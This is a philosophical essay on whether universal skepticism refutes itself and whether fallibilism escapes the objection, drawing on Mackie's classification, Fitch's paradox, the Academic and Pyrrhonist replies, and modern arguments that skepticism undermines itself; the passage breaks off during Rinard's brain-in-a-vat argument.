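# Does Calling All Knowledge Tentative Escape the Self-Refutation Objection to Skepticism?

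## What is the self-refutation objection to skepticism?

Skepticism about knowledge is the view that people know far less than they think they do. The self-refutation objection, one of the oldest replies to it, begins when a skeptic says "Nothing can be known" and someone asks "Do you know that?" If the skeptic answers yes, then the skeptic knows something, but if the skeptic answers no, it is hard to see why anyone should accept the statement. Avnur (2015), replying to a reader who raised the objection, notes that critics already used a version of it against the skeptics of antiquity.

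The objection concerns universal skepticism, the claim that nobody knows anything. Unger (1974) defended this claim in *An Argument for Skepticism*, holding that nobody knows anything about the past or the future, about other people or their own experiences, or even about the simplest truths of mathematics. Narrower forms of skepticism are less vulnerable to the objection. Someone who says only that nobody knows what will happen tomorrow can claim to know this, because the claim is not itself about tomorrow. Universal skepticism has few defenders today. Philosophers mostly discuss it to ask where the arguments for it go wrong, according to Salow (2026) in *Skepticism and Fallibilism*, a review of Jonathan Kvanvig's book of the same name.

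A much larger group of philosophers holds a similar-sounding view called fallibilism, which claims that any belief, however well supported, may be false. "All knowledge is tentative" is its popular form, and its name comes from the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* points out that the claim does not mean all beliefs are false. It concerns people's grounds for belief, not the facts they have beliefs about. Even a belief that "2 + 2 = 4", which could not have been false, can be fallible if, for example, a person learned it by rote from a teacher who got most other sums wrong.

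Some of this fallibility comes from weak eyes, bad memories and poor teachers, and some comes from having to rely on ampliative inferences, whose conclusions go beyond what their premises guarantee. Generalising from cases is one such inference. In Salow's example, the world contains a hundred black ravens and one white one, and an observer has seen only the black ones. Every observation is accurate, but the conclusion that all ravens are black is false. *Inductive Fallibilism* places fallibility in the relation of support between premises and conclusion, and treats the fallibility of people's beliefs as a consequence.

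Fallibilism alone leaves open whether anybody knows anything. But it implies universal skepticism when combined with infallibilism, the view that knowing something is incompatible with any possibility of being wrong about it. Most fallibilists therefore reject infallibilism and believe in fallible knowledge, which rests on grounds that do not guarantee the truth of what the person knows. As Leite describes it in *Fallibilism*, a person can know something even though they could have had exactly the same justification for believing it if it had been false. Leite's example is a homeowner who concludes from the poor state of a lawn that there are moles under it.

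"Fallibilism" can also mean an anti-dogmatic attitude, a willingness to give a fair hearing to arguments against any of one's beliefs. According to Leite, almost all philosophers of knowledge endorse this attitude. People can have it and still claim to know things. Unger used "dogmatism" for the denial of skepticism. Black (1974), in *An Immoderate Skepticism, Some Comments on Professor Unger's Paper*, objected that Unger used the word both for the modest thesis that somebody knows something and for a refusal to let further evidence count. Black imagined being charged with publishing Unger's essay as his own. He would know he was innocent but could still see that the prosecution's evidence was relevant and needed an answer.

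### What the contradiction proves

The critic's question has a short proof behind it. The only substantial premise is factivity, the principle that only truths can be known.

1. Suppose that someone, say Ann, knows that nobody knows anything.
2. By factivity, what Ann knows is true.
3. So nobody knows anything.
4. So Ann, in particular, does not know that nobody knows anything.
5. Line 4 contradicts line 1. The supposition is therefore false, and since Ann could be anyone, nobody knows that nobody knows anything.

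Let K*p* mean "someone knows that *p*", and let S be the skeptical thesis that there is no *p* such that K*p*. Knowledge is factive, so KS → S. If S is true, no one knows S, so S → ¬KS. Together these yield KS → ¬KS, hence ¬KS. The same argument applies to the stronger thesis that nothing *can* be known, since anyone who knew it would show that something can be known.

The proof establishes ¬KS, that nobody can know universal skepticism to be true, but it does not establish ¬S, that universal skepticism is false. In a universe without minds, for example, nobody would know anything, including the fact that nobody knows anything. Avnur explains the difference by separating the content of a view from the attitude of a person who holds it. The skeptical view does not include the claim that someone can know it. Adding that claim would make the view contradictory ("it can be known that nothing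 can be known"), but the skeptic does not need to add it.

The non-skeptical sentence "*p*, and nobody knows that *p*" follows the same pattern. Let *p* be whichever is true, that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died or that he had an odd number. No one counted, so the sentence is almost certainly true, yet no one could ever know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets out the proof. Suppose someone knows the whole sentence. Whoever knows a conjunction knows each half, so someone knows that *p*, and someone also knows that nobody knows that *p*. By factivity, it follows that nobody knows that *p*, which contradicts the claim that someone does.

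Frederic Fitch published this reasoning in 1963. He had learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars later identified as the logician Alonzo Church. The reasoning became famous as a paradox because it shows that anyone who accepts ordinary logic and the principle that every truth can be known must also accept that every truth is actually known by someone.

To get from "nobody can know that skepticism is true" to "skepticism is false", a critic needs a principle like "every truth can be known". Fitch's proof makes such a principle hard to accept, because it shows that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. Philosophers have proposed many repairs. Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, would stop the principle from applying automatically to conjunctions, arguing that a person may be able to grasp each of two propositions but not their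 combination. A critic who adopts a restricted principle then has to show that it still covers "nobody knows anything".

Factivity has a few opponents. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026) argues that evidence never assures anyone that a claim about the world is true, and proposes counting well-supported beliefs as knowledge whether or not they are true. On that definition, the derivation stops at line 2. A person with strong evidence for universal skepticism could know it, but it would then be false because somebody would know something. This result is consistent, but a skeptic would be unlikely to welcome it.

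### Three charges

People who ask "Do you know that?" may be making any of three complaints, and they often make all three at once. The falsity charge is that universal skepticism is false. The assertion charge is that nobody can know it or properly assert it. The argument charge is that anyone who argues for it uses the knowledge it denies.

Black's reply to Unger shows how easily the argument charge and the assertion charge can be conflated. Black wrote that if nobody knows anything, then Unger doesn't know what he is saying or whether any reason supports his conclusion, and his whole paper could be gibberish without anyone knowing it. The remark about reasons belongs to the argument charge, and the remark about gibberish belongs to the assertion charge. Neither remark is a reason to think Unger's conclusion is false. Black called the retort relevant but "too facile to be satisfying", and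 went on to attack Unger's premises.

Philosophers usually sort such cases with a classification that J. L. Mackie published in 1964. In *«Everything is True», «Everything is False»*, Castagnoli criticises parts of it but judges it still the best available more than forty years later. Brandon (1982) restates it informally in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*. Mackie works with operators, which are phrases such as "John knows that" or "it is true that" that turn one proposition into another. In the table, *d* stands for any such phrase.

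| Kind of self-refutation | Condition on the operator | Example | What is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | None | Shouting "I am not shouting" | Conveying a truth in that particular way |
| Absolute, with a truth-entailing operator | "*d* that *p*" entails *p* | "John knows that John knows nothing" | The truth of the whole sentence, though John may in fact know nothing |
| Absolute, with a prefixable operator | *p* entails "*d* that *p*" | "Nothing is true" | The truth of the thesis itself |
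| Operational | Asserting *p* commits the speaker to asserting "*d* that *p*" | "I believe nothing" | Coherent assertion by that speaker, though the content may be true |

A proposition can be operationally self-refuting and still be true. Brandon makes this point against the legal philosopher John Finnis, who took operational self-refutation to show that a proposition is inevitably false. Brandon's example is "Descartes is not thinking." Descartes could never have coherently asserted this, but it is true now and was often true while he lived.

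The falsity charge fails as a charge of *self*-refutation because "someone knows that" is not a prefixable operator. If it were, the truth of universal skepticism would entail that someone knows it, so somebody would know something and universal skepticism would be false. But as Brandon observes, "grass is green" does not entail that John knows it, and replacing "John" with "someone" helps only if every truth is known by someone. Fitch's proof derives this same consequence from the view that all truths are knowable, which is a problem for people who hold that view. Universal skepticism may well be false, but a critic has to show this another way, for instance by pointing to something that somebody knows.

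The part of the assertion charge that concerns knowledge falls under Mackie's law for truth-entailing operators, and the five-line proof above is an instance of that law. The sentence that cannot be true is "someone knows that nobody knows anything". Castagnoli doubts that this should be called "self-refutation", because a sentence that entails both halves of a contradiction is simply self-contradictory. Mackie came close to conceding this. The point is partly about labels, but it also means that the contradiction lies in a sentence the skeptic need not utter.

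The argument charge fits Mackie's scheme least well, because Mackie was classifying propositions and this charge concerns how a proposition is supported. Unger's argument has two premises: if someone knows something, it is all right for them to be absolutely certain of it; and it is never all right to be absolutely certain of anything. If the conclusion is true, nobody knows either premise or that the conclusion follows from them. If offering a premise amounts to asserting it, this is the assertion charge applied to the premises, and so a case of operational self-refutation. Otherwise, it is better to call the position self-undermining, meaning that it removes its own support without thereby being shown false. Salow regards this instability, which appears once skeptics extend their doubts to logic and the theory of knowledge, as one of the main challenges to skepticism as a positive position.

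### The rule behind the question

The remaining claim is that nobody can properly *assert* universal skepticism, which the five-line proof does not establish. A person who says "nobody knows anything" has not mentioned their own knowledge, and they can answer "Do you know that?" with "No" without contradicting themselves. The objection requires the further premise that whoever asserts something represents themselves as knowing it.

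The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects a fair amount of evidence for this premise. G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. He thought this was because a speaker who flatly asserts something implies that they know it. Unger added that "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to an assertion, and that "I never said I knew" is not an acceptable answer. Timothy Williamson proposed the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. On his view, the rule partly constitutes assertion, much as the rules of chess constitute chess, and "Do you know that?" challenges the speaker's authority to make the assertion. Lotteries seem to support the rule. Before the draw, many people find it wrong to tell a ticket-holder flatly "Your ticket will lose", even when the odds against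 the ticket are enormous. The rule explains this if nobody yet knows that the ticket will lose.

Given this rule, "I know that" meets Mackie's condition for operational self-refutation. A speaker who asserts that nobody knows anything is committed to "I know that nobody knows anything", which entails that somebody knows something. The skeptic's statement therefore has the same fault as Moore's sentence about dogs. The fault comes from asserting the thesis, so a skeptic who offers it as a guess or as something to consider avoids the fault.

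However, skepticism does not require a skeptic to accept the rule. This matters if Castagnoli is right that a self-refutation argument may use only the thesis itself and whatever its defender has granted or must grant because of it. Other philosophers propose that a speaker needs only a true claim, a sincere belief, or a reasonable belief. Under any of these rules, a skeptic who denies knowledge but allows reasonable belief could properly assert the thesis, given a good enough case for it. A skeptic who also denies that any belief is reasonable would still face the objection under the rule requiring reasonable belief.

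Experiments on the question have produced conflicting results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*. In a 2013 study by John Turri, participants read about Maria, a watch collector whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex. Most said that she should not tell a guest she has one, which favours a rule requiring truth or knowledge. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel later removed the detail that Maria knew the inventory was sometimes wrong, and asked whether her statement was permissible instead of whether she should make it. Most participants then said it was permissible. Markus Kneer got similar results in several cultures. The latest studies favour a rule of justified belief, though the entry does not present the matter as settled. If that rule is correct, the assertion charge is much weaker against a skeptic who attacks only knowledge.

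Unger instead accepted the charge. In his 1975 book, *Ignorance*, he goes on to argue that no one can ever believe, or even say, that anything is the case. This is consistent with his other views, but it means that, by his own account, he makes no claims in the book.

### From "nothing is known" to "everything known is tentative"

Fallibilists propose an easier escape, replacing "nothing is known" with "everything known is tentative". Someone who says this can answer "Do you know that?" with "Yes, tentatively", though whether the claim holds up when applied to itself is a separate question. The fallibilist can also accept the knowledge rule for assertion. Some critics think a fallibilist may say only "so far as I know, *p*", but Leite argues that if people can know things on grounds that do not guarantee them, they can meet the rule and assert *p* outright.

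Much depends on what "tentative" means, and writers on fallibilism do not always distinguish its meanings. *Charles S. Peirce's Universal Fallibilism* (2000), a dissertation that places Peirce between skepticism and dogmatism, describes all claims to knowledge, including mathematical ones, as "uncertain and provisional". "Provisional" suggests an attitude of readiness to revise the claim if good reasons turn up, while "uncertain" suggests a degree of certainty that is less than complete. People also call a claim tentative when they mean that its content is only approximately true, as a first measurement or an early theory might be.

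An ordinary belief can be open to revision, uncertain or approximate without being all three. A mathematician may be willing to reconsider a theorem that is exact and has a proof nobody has faulted. A gambler may think a horse only slightly more likely to win than to lose, yet refuse to consider any objection to that estimate. A schoolchild can be quite certain that π is roughly 3.14.

"All knowledge is tentative" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test. If it recommends an attitude, the test is whether a person can keep every belief open to criticism, including the recommendation itself and the standards they use to judge criticism. If it means that no knowledge is fully certain, the test is whether every claim can be less than certain, including claims about how certain other claims are, and whether a person can know something while admitting that they might be wrong.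 If it means that what we know is only approximately true, the difficulty is that knowledge is factive, meaning that people can know only what is true. "The Earth is a sphere" is approximately true but strictly false, so nobody knows it. People do know that the Earth is roughly a sphere, but that is simply true. A fallibilist who means "tentative" in this third sense has to explain how knowledge can be approximate without giving up factivity or turning every approximation into an exact truth about what is roughly so.

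## What are the classic replies to the objection?

Most of the replies go back to a long quarrel between the Stoics and the Academy, the school Plato founded in Athens. Arcesilaus became head of the Academy around 270 BC and turned it towards skepticism, and Carneades led it in the following century. Neither left any philosophical writings, and much of what survives of their arguments is in Cicero's *Academica*, a dialogue of 45 BC (translated by H. Rackham, 1933). In it, the Roman general Lucullus argues against the skeptics, using a case he learned from Antiochus, a philosopher who had left their school. Cicero, also a character in the dialogue, answers him.

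The Stoics held that some impressions guarantee their own truth. Zeno, their founder, defined such an impression as one that comes from a real object and has a form it could not have had if it came from anything else. A person who accepts an impression of this kind "grasps" the fact, and without grasping there is no knowledge. The Academics replied that no impression meets the definition. Cicero gives their argument in four steps:

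1. Some impressions are true and others false, and nobody can grasp what is false.
2. For every true impression there could be a false one exactly like it.
3. If two impressions are exactly alike, it cannot be that one is graspable and the other is not.
4. So nobody can grasp anything.

The second step rests on cases such as identical twins, eggs, dreams and madness. In modern terms, the Academics argued from an infallibilist definition of knowledge to universal skepticism. Their opponents immediately asked whether the Academics had grasped that conclusion.

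The opponents were mainly pressing the assertion charge. Castagnoli's *Ancient Self-Refutation* (2010) studies more than a dozen classes of Greek and Roman self-refutation arguments. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Ancient Self-refutation* (2011), his main thesis is that these arguments try to show that the opponent cannot consistently maintain a position in a debate, not that the position is false.

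### Exempting the thesis from itself

The simplest reply is to make an exception and say that nothing can be known except the fact that nothing else can. The Stoic Antipater urged the skeptics to say this and thought it was consistent. According to Cicero, Carneades refused. He argued that someone who says nothing can be grasped has made no exception, so even that claim cannot be grasped.

Antipater was right that the exemption is consistent. Let E be the claim "nothing except E is known". If someone knows E, then by factivity E is true, and E allows only itself to be known. But if someone knows E, the original thesis that nobody knows anything is false. The exemption answers the assertion charge for E by conceding the falsity charge against universal skepticism.

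The skeptic will also find it hard to stop at one exception. A person who knows E can infer that nobody knows that snow is white. If inference from known premises gives knowledge, they know a second thing, and E is false. The skeptic could also exempt E's consequences, but there is one for every subject on which people are ignorant. To know E by argument, the skeptic must also exempt the reasons for E, so the argument charge remains.

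Cicero gives the best reason for refusing Antipater's offer to exempt the claim that nothing can be known. If a wise person could recognise by some mark that this claim was known, they would use the same mark for other claims. To justify the exemption, Antipater needed to explain why the mark would work only once, and he did not.

Writers since antiquity have nevertheless reported that the Academics exempted their thesis from its own scope. Aulus Gellius, a Roman author of the second century AD, said that the Academics, unlike other skeptics, "as it were" grasp the very fact that nothing can be grasped. Cicero's evidence is against this. In his account a Stoic proposes the exemption, the leading Academic Carneades rejects it, and even Antiochus thinks it self-contradictory. Cicero also says that Socrates had claimed to know at least that he knew nothing, and that Arcesilaus, a century before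 Carneades, denied knowing even that.

The *Academica* comes closest to an exemption at the end, when the character Catulus says that a wise person will hold opinions while knowing that nothing can be grasped. In Allen's translation, in *Radicalism and Moderation in the New Academy* (2022), Catulus adds that he assents "vehemently" to the view that nothing can be grasped. Taken strictly, "knowing" would be an exemption, but Catulus may be speaking loosely, and assenting vehemently to a claim is not the same as claiming to know it. Academics of Cicero's time did put the thesis forward as their own, which may be how the report arose.

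### Including the thesis and holding it as plausible

A skeptic who does not exempt the thesis from itself must answer "No" to "Do you know that?" Metrodorus of Chios, a pupil of the atomist Democritus, built this answer into his thesis before the Academy turned skeptical. He opened his book *On Nature* by denying that anyone knows anything, including whether they have knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) takes the wording as a sign that he saw how a simpler statement could be turned against itself.

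A bare "No" is consistent but gives nobody a reason to agree. Carneades supplied one with his account of the persuasive impression, *pithanon* in Greek, which Cicero translated as *probabile*. An impression is true or false depending on its relation to its object, and convincing or unconvincing depending on its relation to the person who has it. Nobody can check directly whether an impression is true, but people can notice whether it convinces them and test a convincing one before relying on it. They can check whether it fits with their other impressions and, if the matter is important, examine each of those in turn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* compares this to cross-examining a witness in court.

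Sextus Empiricus, a later skeptic, illustrates the tests with a man who sees a coil of rope in a dark room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. The man turns back and finds that the coil does not move, but he remembers that snakes are sluggish in winter. He prods it with a stick and only then concludes that it is a rope. Cicero describes a passenger boarding a ship for a four-mile trip in calm weather with a good helmsman. The passenger has not grasped that the ship will arrive, but its arrival is probable, and that is enough for going aboard. In these texts, "probable" means that an impression deserves approval after whatever checks the occasion allows, and it does not refer to a numerical probability.

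Antiochus accepted that Antipater's demand was clumsy and tried to improve on it. He argued that a school of philosophy has doctrines, and that holding a doctrine requires being sure of it. The Academy's central doctrine was "Nothing can be grasped," which the Academics used to tell people which impressions to accept and which to reject. They could be hesitant about everything else, but they had to be sure of this. As Cicero has Lucullus report, Antiochus concluded that they ought to say they had grasped it, which is the same exemption Antipater had demanded.

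Cicero replies that Antiochus talks as though the wise person's only doctrine were that nothing can be grasped. Wise people need doctrines for everything they do, and the Academic holds all of them, including this one, as probable. The thesis thus applies to itself and is treated like any other view. Some things are still more doubtful than others. The wise person has no idea whether the number of the stars is odd or even, but can give a definite answer about a duty or a subject they have practised for years, though they have not grasped that the answer is right.

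The reply depends on whether a person can call some things probable without a way to recognise truth. Lucullus doubted it. He argued that if no feature belongs only to true impressions, careful checking has nothing to find, and someone who admits that a fully checked impression may still be false has no reason to trust the checking. Augustine later made a similar objection to the Academics' word "truth-like". Cicero answers that everybody is in this position, since even the Stoics sail, sow crops and marry on the strength of what is merely probable. This shows that people can act on probabilities, but less clearly that they are right to.

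Antiochus had another objection, which Cicero calls one of the most famous and which had upset Philo of Larissa, the last head of the Academy. The Academic argument relies on the premise that some impressions are false. Antiochus said that a person must have noticed a difference between true and false impressions to accept this premise, but another premise denies that there is any difference to notice. This is an early form of the argument charge. Cicero answers that some things do appear true and others false, and that this is enough to approve the premise but not to claim to have grasped it.

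Cicero could have made a stronger argument, that we can conclude some impressions are false without being able to tell which ones. A tower that looks round from a distance and square from close up cannot be both, so at least one of those impressions is false.

The Academics disagreed about what attitude this reply involves. Carneades had sometimes argued that the wise person will hold opinions. Clitomachus, his pupil and eventual successor, thought he had said this only for the sake of argument, but Philo and Metrodorus of Stratonicea, another of Carneades' pupils, thought it was his own view.

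Clitomachus said that withholding assent could mean either refusing to accept any impression as true or refusing to give any answer, whether approving or disapproving. Cicero reports that, for Clitomachus, the wise person withholds assent only in the first sense, and is still guided by what is probable and answers "yes" or "no" accordingly. Philo's party allowed people to assent, provided they realised that they were only forming an opinion.

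Allen argues that Clitomachus and Philo's side disagreed about the standard for assent, but hardly differed in how many views they held or how firmly they held them. A person who assents in the Stoic sense treats the question as closed and cannot sincerely add "but for all I know, it isn't so". Clitomachus kept that standard, found that nobody ever meets it, and gave up assent. Philo's side used a more relaxed notion of assent that included the proviso "I might be wrong". On this notion, a person who made the best use of the evidence but turned out to be mistaken need not have been at fault.

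Philo later went further in two books written at Rome, where he said that knowledge is impossible only by the Stoic definition, and that the Academics had never meant to deny that people know things in some other sense. The books angered Antiochus, who objected that a true impression that could equally well have been false cannot give a person knowledge. He argued that by dropping the Stoic condition, which excludes such impressions, Philo had removed the difference between the knowable and the unknowable and returned to the skepticism he wanted to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philo of Larissa* counts the view in the Roman books as a third Academic position, distinct from both Clitomachus's and the milder skepticism that allowed opinions.

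The Academic reply is the earliest developed form of the answer modern fallibilists give, and it already conflates the different meanings of "tentative". Cicero says in his preface that Academics remain free to judge for themselves because no master's doctrines bind them, that they hold many views as probable but can hardly affirm them as certain, and that they argue both sides of a question to reach the truth or the nearest approximation to it. The first remark describes an attitude, the second a degree of certainty, and the third conclusions that may be only roughly right.

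The Academics Clitomachus and, for most of his career, Philo held tentatively that there is no knowledge, whereas fallibilists hold that there is knowledge and that it is tentative. Of the two Academics, only Philo could have answered "Do you know that?" with "Yes", and only when he held the position in his Roman books.

Holding skepticism as plausible answers the assertion charge if people may assert what they find plausible. If they may assert only what they know, the reply fails, unless Clitomachus's "yes" without assent doesn't count as an assertion. The reply also partly answers the argument charge, since plausible premises can give a plausible conclusion some support. But a skeptic who replies this way can no longer claim to have established that skepticism is true.

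### Asserting nothing

Some skeptics thought the Academics had conceded too much by having any doctrines. In the first century BC, Aenesidemus founded a rival movement and named it after Pyrrho, a contemporary of Aristotle. According to Frede in *The Sceptics*, he founded it partly because the Academics of his day claimed that nothing can be known for certain. Pyrrhonists made no such claim. The fullest surviving account of their outlook is by Sextus Empiricus, who lived in the second or third century AD.

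Sextus describes skepticism as the ability to set an equally convincing argument against any argument about how things really are. The skeptic finds no way to decide between the two, suspends judgement, and then finds peace of mind. The obvious objection is that Pyrrhonist slogans such as "no more this than that", "I determine nothing" and "everything is ungraspable" sound like doctrines.

Sextus discusses skeptical slogans such as "no more this than that" near the beginning of his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. Skeptics accept what their experience forces on them, so a skeptic who feels hot will not say "I think I am not hot". But holding a doctrine means accepting something about matters that are not evident, and skeptics do not do this even when they utter the slogans. Someone who holds a doctrine treats it as true, whereas the skeptic treats "no more this than that" as applying to itself,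 so that it is no more true than false and cancels itself along with everything else. Sextus compares it to "everything is false", which implies that it is itself false. Most importantly, he adds, skeptics who use these phrases report how things appear to them and affirm nothing about the world outside.

Later in the *Outlines*, Sextus explains the skeptics' phrases. "Everything is ungraspable" means that all the disputed matters the speaker has examined so far *appear* ungraspable to them. The phrase reports only the speaker's own experience, and makes no claim about questions they have not examined or about what other people can know. Sextus adds that skeptics do not insist that any of their phrases is true, because the phrases can cancel themselves, like purgative drugs that leave the body together with the fluids they drive out.

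A harder case comes at the end of *Against the Logicians*, after Sextus has argued at length that there is no such thing as proof. His opponents object that if his argument is not a proof, it is not convincing, and if it is a proof, then at least one proof exists and his conclusion is false.

Sextus replies that if the question is so easy, his opponents should answer it themselves. He also says that skeptics find the argument against proof merely persuasive at present, and do not know whether it will still persuade them later. They find the arguments for proof strong too, so they suspend judgement. This reply rejects the opponents' assumption that an argument is either a proof or worthless.

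He also considers what follows if the argument is a proof. Proofs have true conclusions, so it would be true that there are no proofs, and then this argument would not be one. Let P*a* mean "argument *a* is a proof", where the conclusion of *a* is that no proof exists:

- If P*a*, then no proof exists.
- If no proof exists, then ¬P*a*.
- So if P*a*, then ¬P*a*, and hence ¬P*a*.

This argument has the same form and the same limit as the proof that nobody can know universal skepticism. It shows that nobody can prove that there are no proofs, but not that any proofs exist, because ruling out the skeptic's argument as a proof doesn't establish that any other argument is one.

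Sextus gives two replies to the objection that the skeptic's argument against proof "tosses itself out". The first is that "there is no proof" could mean "there is no proof but this one", just as people who call Zeus the father of gods and men don't mean that he fathered himself. The second is that even if the argument does toss itself out, this does not establish that proof exists. Fire burns itself up together with the wood, and purgatives drive themselves out together with the fluids. Likewise, the skeptic can reach the end of the argument against proof and then do away with it, as a person can climb to a high place by a ladder and then kick the ladder over.

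Scholars disagree about whether Sextus accepts the charge of self-refutation here. Mark McPherran argued in 1987 that Sextus even welcomes it, as part of a treatment. On McPherran's reading, the skeptic is first persuaded by the argument that there is no proof, later sees that it refutes itself and gives it up, and is then free of commitments on either side. Robert Fogelin and R. J. Hankinson also say the Pyrrhonists accept self-refutation.

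Castagnoli disagrees, and much of his case rests on vocabulary. The Greek for self-refutation is *peritropē*, "reversal", which leaves a speaker committed to the opposite of what they said. Sextus uses this language for his opponents' accusation. He describes the effect of his own words with a verb related to *perigraphē*, "bracketing" or "cancelling", which leaves the speaker committed to nothing. Castagnoli adds that the argument against proof cancels itself only if we suppose it is a proof, so Sextus can still use it as a merely persuasive argument.

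Castagnoli's reading fits the passage on proof well, since Sextus says there that the result does not establish the opposite view. The *Outlines* are harder to reconcile with it, because Sextus illustrates how his phrases work with "Everything is false", a standard example of a claim that entails its own falsity. He may have chosen the example only because it applies to itself. His images support both readings. A fire goes out as it uses up the wood, but a climber kicks the ladder away only after climbing it, which is closer to McPherran's two stages. On either reading, the skeptic does not end up affirming that proof exists.

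Renata Ziemińska objected in 2012 that cancelling one's own words is no better than refuting them, because it evades the debate and ends rational discussion. This seems too strong for the argument against proof. A skeptic who says "this is not a proof, but see whether it persuades you" is still offering something to discuss. The objection has more force against the slogans, because a person who only reports how things appear to them gives nobody else a reason to see them that way. Sextus would not have minded much, since at the end of the *Outlines* he compares the skeptic to a doctor who uses strong arguments on patients with severe conceit and weaker ones on those with mild conceit.

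The most thorough answer to the assertion charge is to assert nothing, which also leaves the falsity charge with no thesis to apply to. This reply meets the argument charge too, if the skeptic argues to bring about a state of mind and not to support a conclusion. But it works only if people can speak and live without asserting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) describes Pyrrhonists as having no beliefs on philosophical, scientific or theoretical matters, and on some interpretations no beliefs at all. Pyrrhonists who give up only theoretical beliefs can still believe that lunch is ready, but it is hard to see how someone with no beliefs could follow an argument, since that seems to involve believing that one thing was said before another.

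### Arguing only from the opponent's premises

A skeptic can also argue without asserting any premises. In Cicero's example, Epicurus held that if even one sense impression is false, nothing can be grasped, and the Stoics held that some sense impressions are false. It follows that nothing can be grasped, though the Academics have asserted neither premise. Cicero adds that if the Stoics reject Epicurus's principle, they should argue with Epicurus.

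The example also shows that an argument from borrowed premises can fail, because it binds only someone who accepts all of them. No single opponent accepts both premises here, so neither school has to accept the conclusion. Arcesilaus had a better argument against the Stoics. They held that the wise never have mere opinions, and that accepting an impression without grasping it is having a mere opinion. If nothing can be grasped, the Stoics' own principles imply that the wise will never accept any impression.

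In 1929 Pierre Couissin proposed a "dialectical" interpretation of Arcesilaus and Carneades. On this reading, they only showed that the Stoics were committed to two claims, that nothing can be known and that everyone should suspend judgement, and did not believe either claim themselves. For Thorsrud, the fundamental question about Arcesilaus's skepticism is whether he had a philosophical position or only a practice of argument.

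The chief difficulty for Couissin is that Arcesilaus also explained how to live without knowledge. He said that a person who suspends judgement can act rightly by following what is reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the scholar Henry Maconi's complaint that Arcesilaus would then have knocked his opponent down only to give him "a hand up again". A defender of Couissin can reply that Arcesilaus's account of action was another refutation, aimed at the Stoic view that right action requires knowledge. Allen accepts the dialectical interpretation for Arcesilaus and Carneades but thinks that later Academics, such as Clitomachus and Philo, sincerely held their skeptical views.

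Whatever Arcesilaus intended, arguing from the opponent's premises is the best ancient answer to the argument charge. The skeptic does not need to know the premises, because the opponent claims to know them and also supplies the rules of inference. The skeptic can avoid the assertion charge by asserting nothing, or by asserting only the conditional claim "if your principles are right, nobody knows anything".

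The drawback is that the opponent can escape by giving up one of the principles. Cicero admits that he would not put much effort into disagreeing with a follower of Aristotle who defined grasping without the Stoic clause about what a false impression could not be like. So his case for skepticism was a case against anyone who accepts the Stoics' infallibilist definition and also claims to know things. Philo gave up the definition in his Roman books, and most modern fallibilists have done the same.

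### Restricting skepticism or using it as a method

Modern skeptics more often limit the scope of their doubts than defend a universal claim. A moral skeptic, for example, denies only that anyone knows anything about right and wrong. This denial is a claim about what people know rather than about right and wrong, so the skeptic can consistently claim to know it. Skeptics largely began limiting their claims this way after antiquity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no ancient skeptical school confined itself to questions of value.

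Not every restriction is enough. "Nobody knows anything in philosophy" is itself a philosophical claim, so one can still ask whether the skeptic knows it. "Nobody knows anything about the world outside their own mind" has a less obvious problem. It is about everybody, and other people are part of the world outside the speaker's mind, so anyone who knew it would know something about that world. The skeptic can avoid this by speaking in the first person and saying "I know nothing about the world outside my mind".

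Restricting skepticism to a well-chosen field fully answers the assertion charge and leaves critics to settle the falsity charge on ordinary evidence. It answers the argument charge only if the skeptic's premises also come from outside that field, and often they do not. For example, someone who doubts the senses because square towers look round from a distance relies on the senses to know that the towers are square. A restricted skeptic must also explain why the doubts stop where they do. The Academic argument that a false impression could be exactly like any true one does not seem limited to one subject.

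The other modern reply treats skepticism as a method. In his *Meditations* of 1641, Descartes decided to set aside every opinion he could find any reason to doubt and see whether anything was left. He still called these opinions highly probable, but pretended they were false so that habit would not draw him back to them. A decision to set opinions aside is neither true nor false, so nobody can refute it by asking whether Descartes knew it. At the end of the process, he claimed to know for certain that he existed.

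The Academics had a similar idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cicero*, their skeptical period was unified by a focus on refutation rather than a shared conclusion. The ancient skeptics meant to live by their skepticism, whereas early modern philosophers mostly developed skepticism to defeat it. A method escapes all three charges because it contains no thesis, but for the same reason, a person who uses it has not claimed that nobody knows anything. Anyone who recommends the method still needs a reason, such as that it leads to fewer mistakes, and people can ask whether that claim is known.

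## Do arguments for skepticism undermine themselves?

The question "Do you know that?" challenges the skeptic's conclusion, while the argument charge challenges the skeptic's reasoning. Since the 1990s, several philosophers have developed a stronger form of this charge, mostly against external world skepticism, the view that nobody knows anything, or much, about the world outside their own mind. They argue that this view undermines itself, even though its premises are about evidence and inference rather than physical objects. If the reasons for doubting the external world are good, they argue, then equally good reasons count against memory, and then against reasoning itself.

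### How the doubt spreads

Rinard (2018), in *Reasoning One's Way out of Skepticism*, wants to persuade a convinced skeptic using only premises that a skeptic could accept. She starts from the skeptic's own argument, which compares two hypotheses about a person, Ann. In the normal case, the world is largely as Ann believes it to be, while in the other she is a bodiless brain in a vat with exactly the same experiences.

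1. Ann's basic evidence about the external world is limited to how it appears to her.
2. This evidence is neutral between the two hypotheses, since both predict the same appearances.
3. Apart from the evidence, neither hypothesis is more worthy of belief.
4. So Ann neither knows nor has justification for believing that she is not a brain in a vat.
5. If she has neither knowledge of a claim nor justification for it, she also has neither for anything that she knows entails it.
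6. So she neither knows nor has justification for believing that she has hands, or most other things about the external world.

Line 5 is a version of the closure principle, the principle that we know what we can deduce from what we know.

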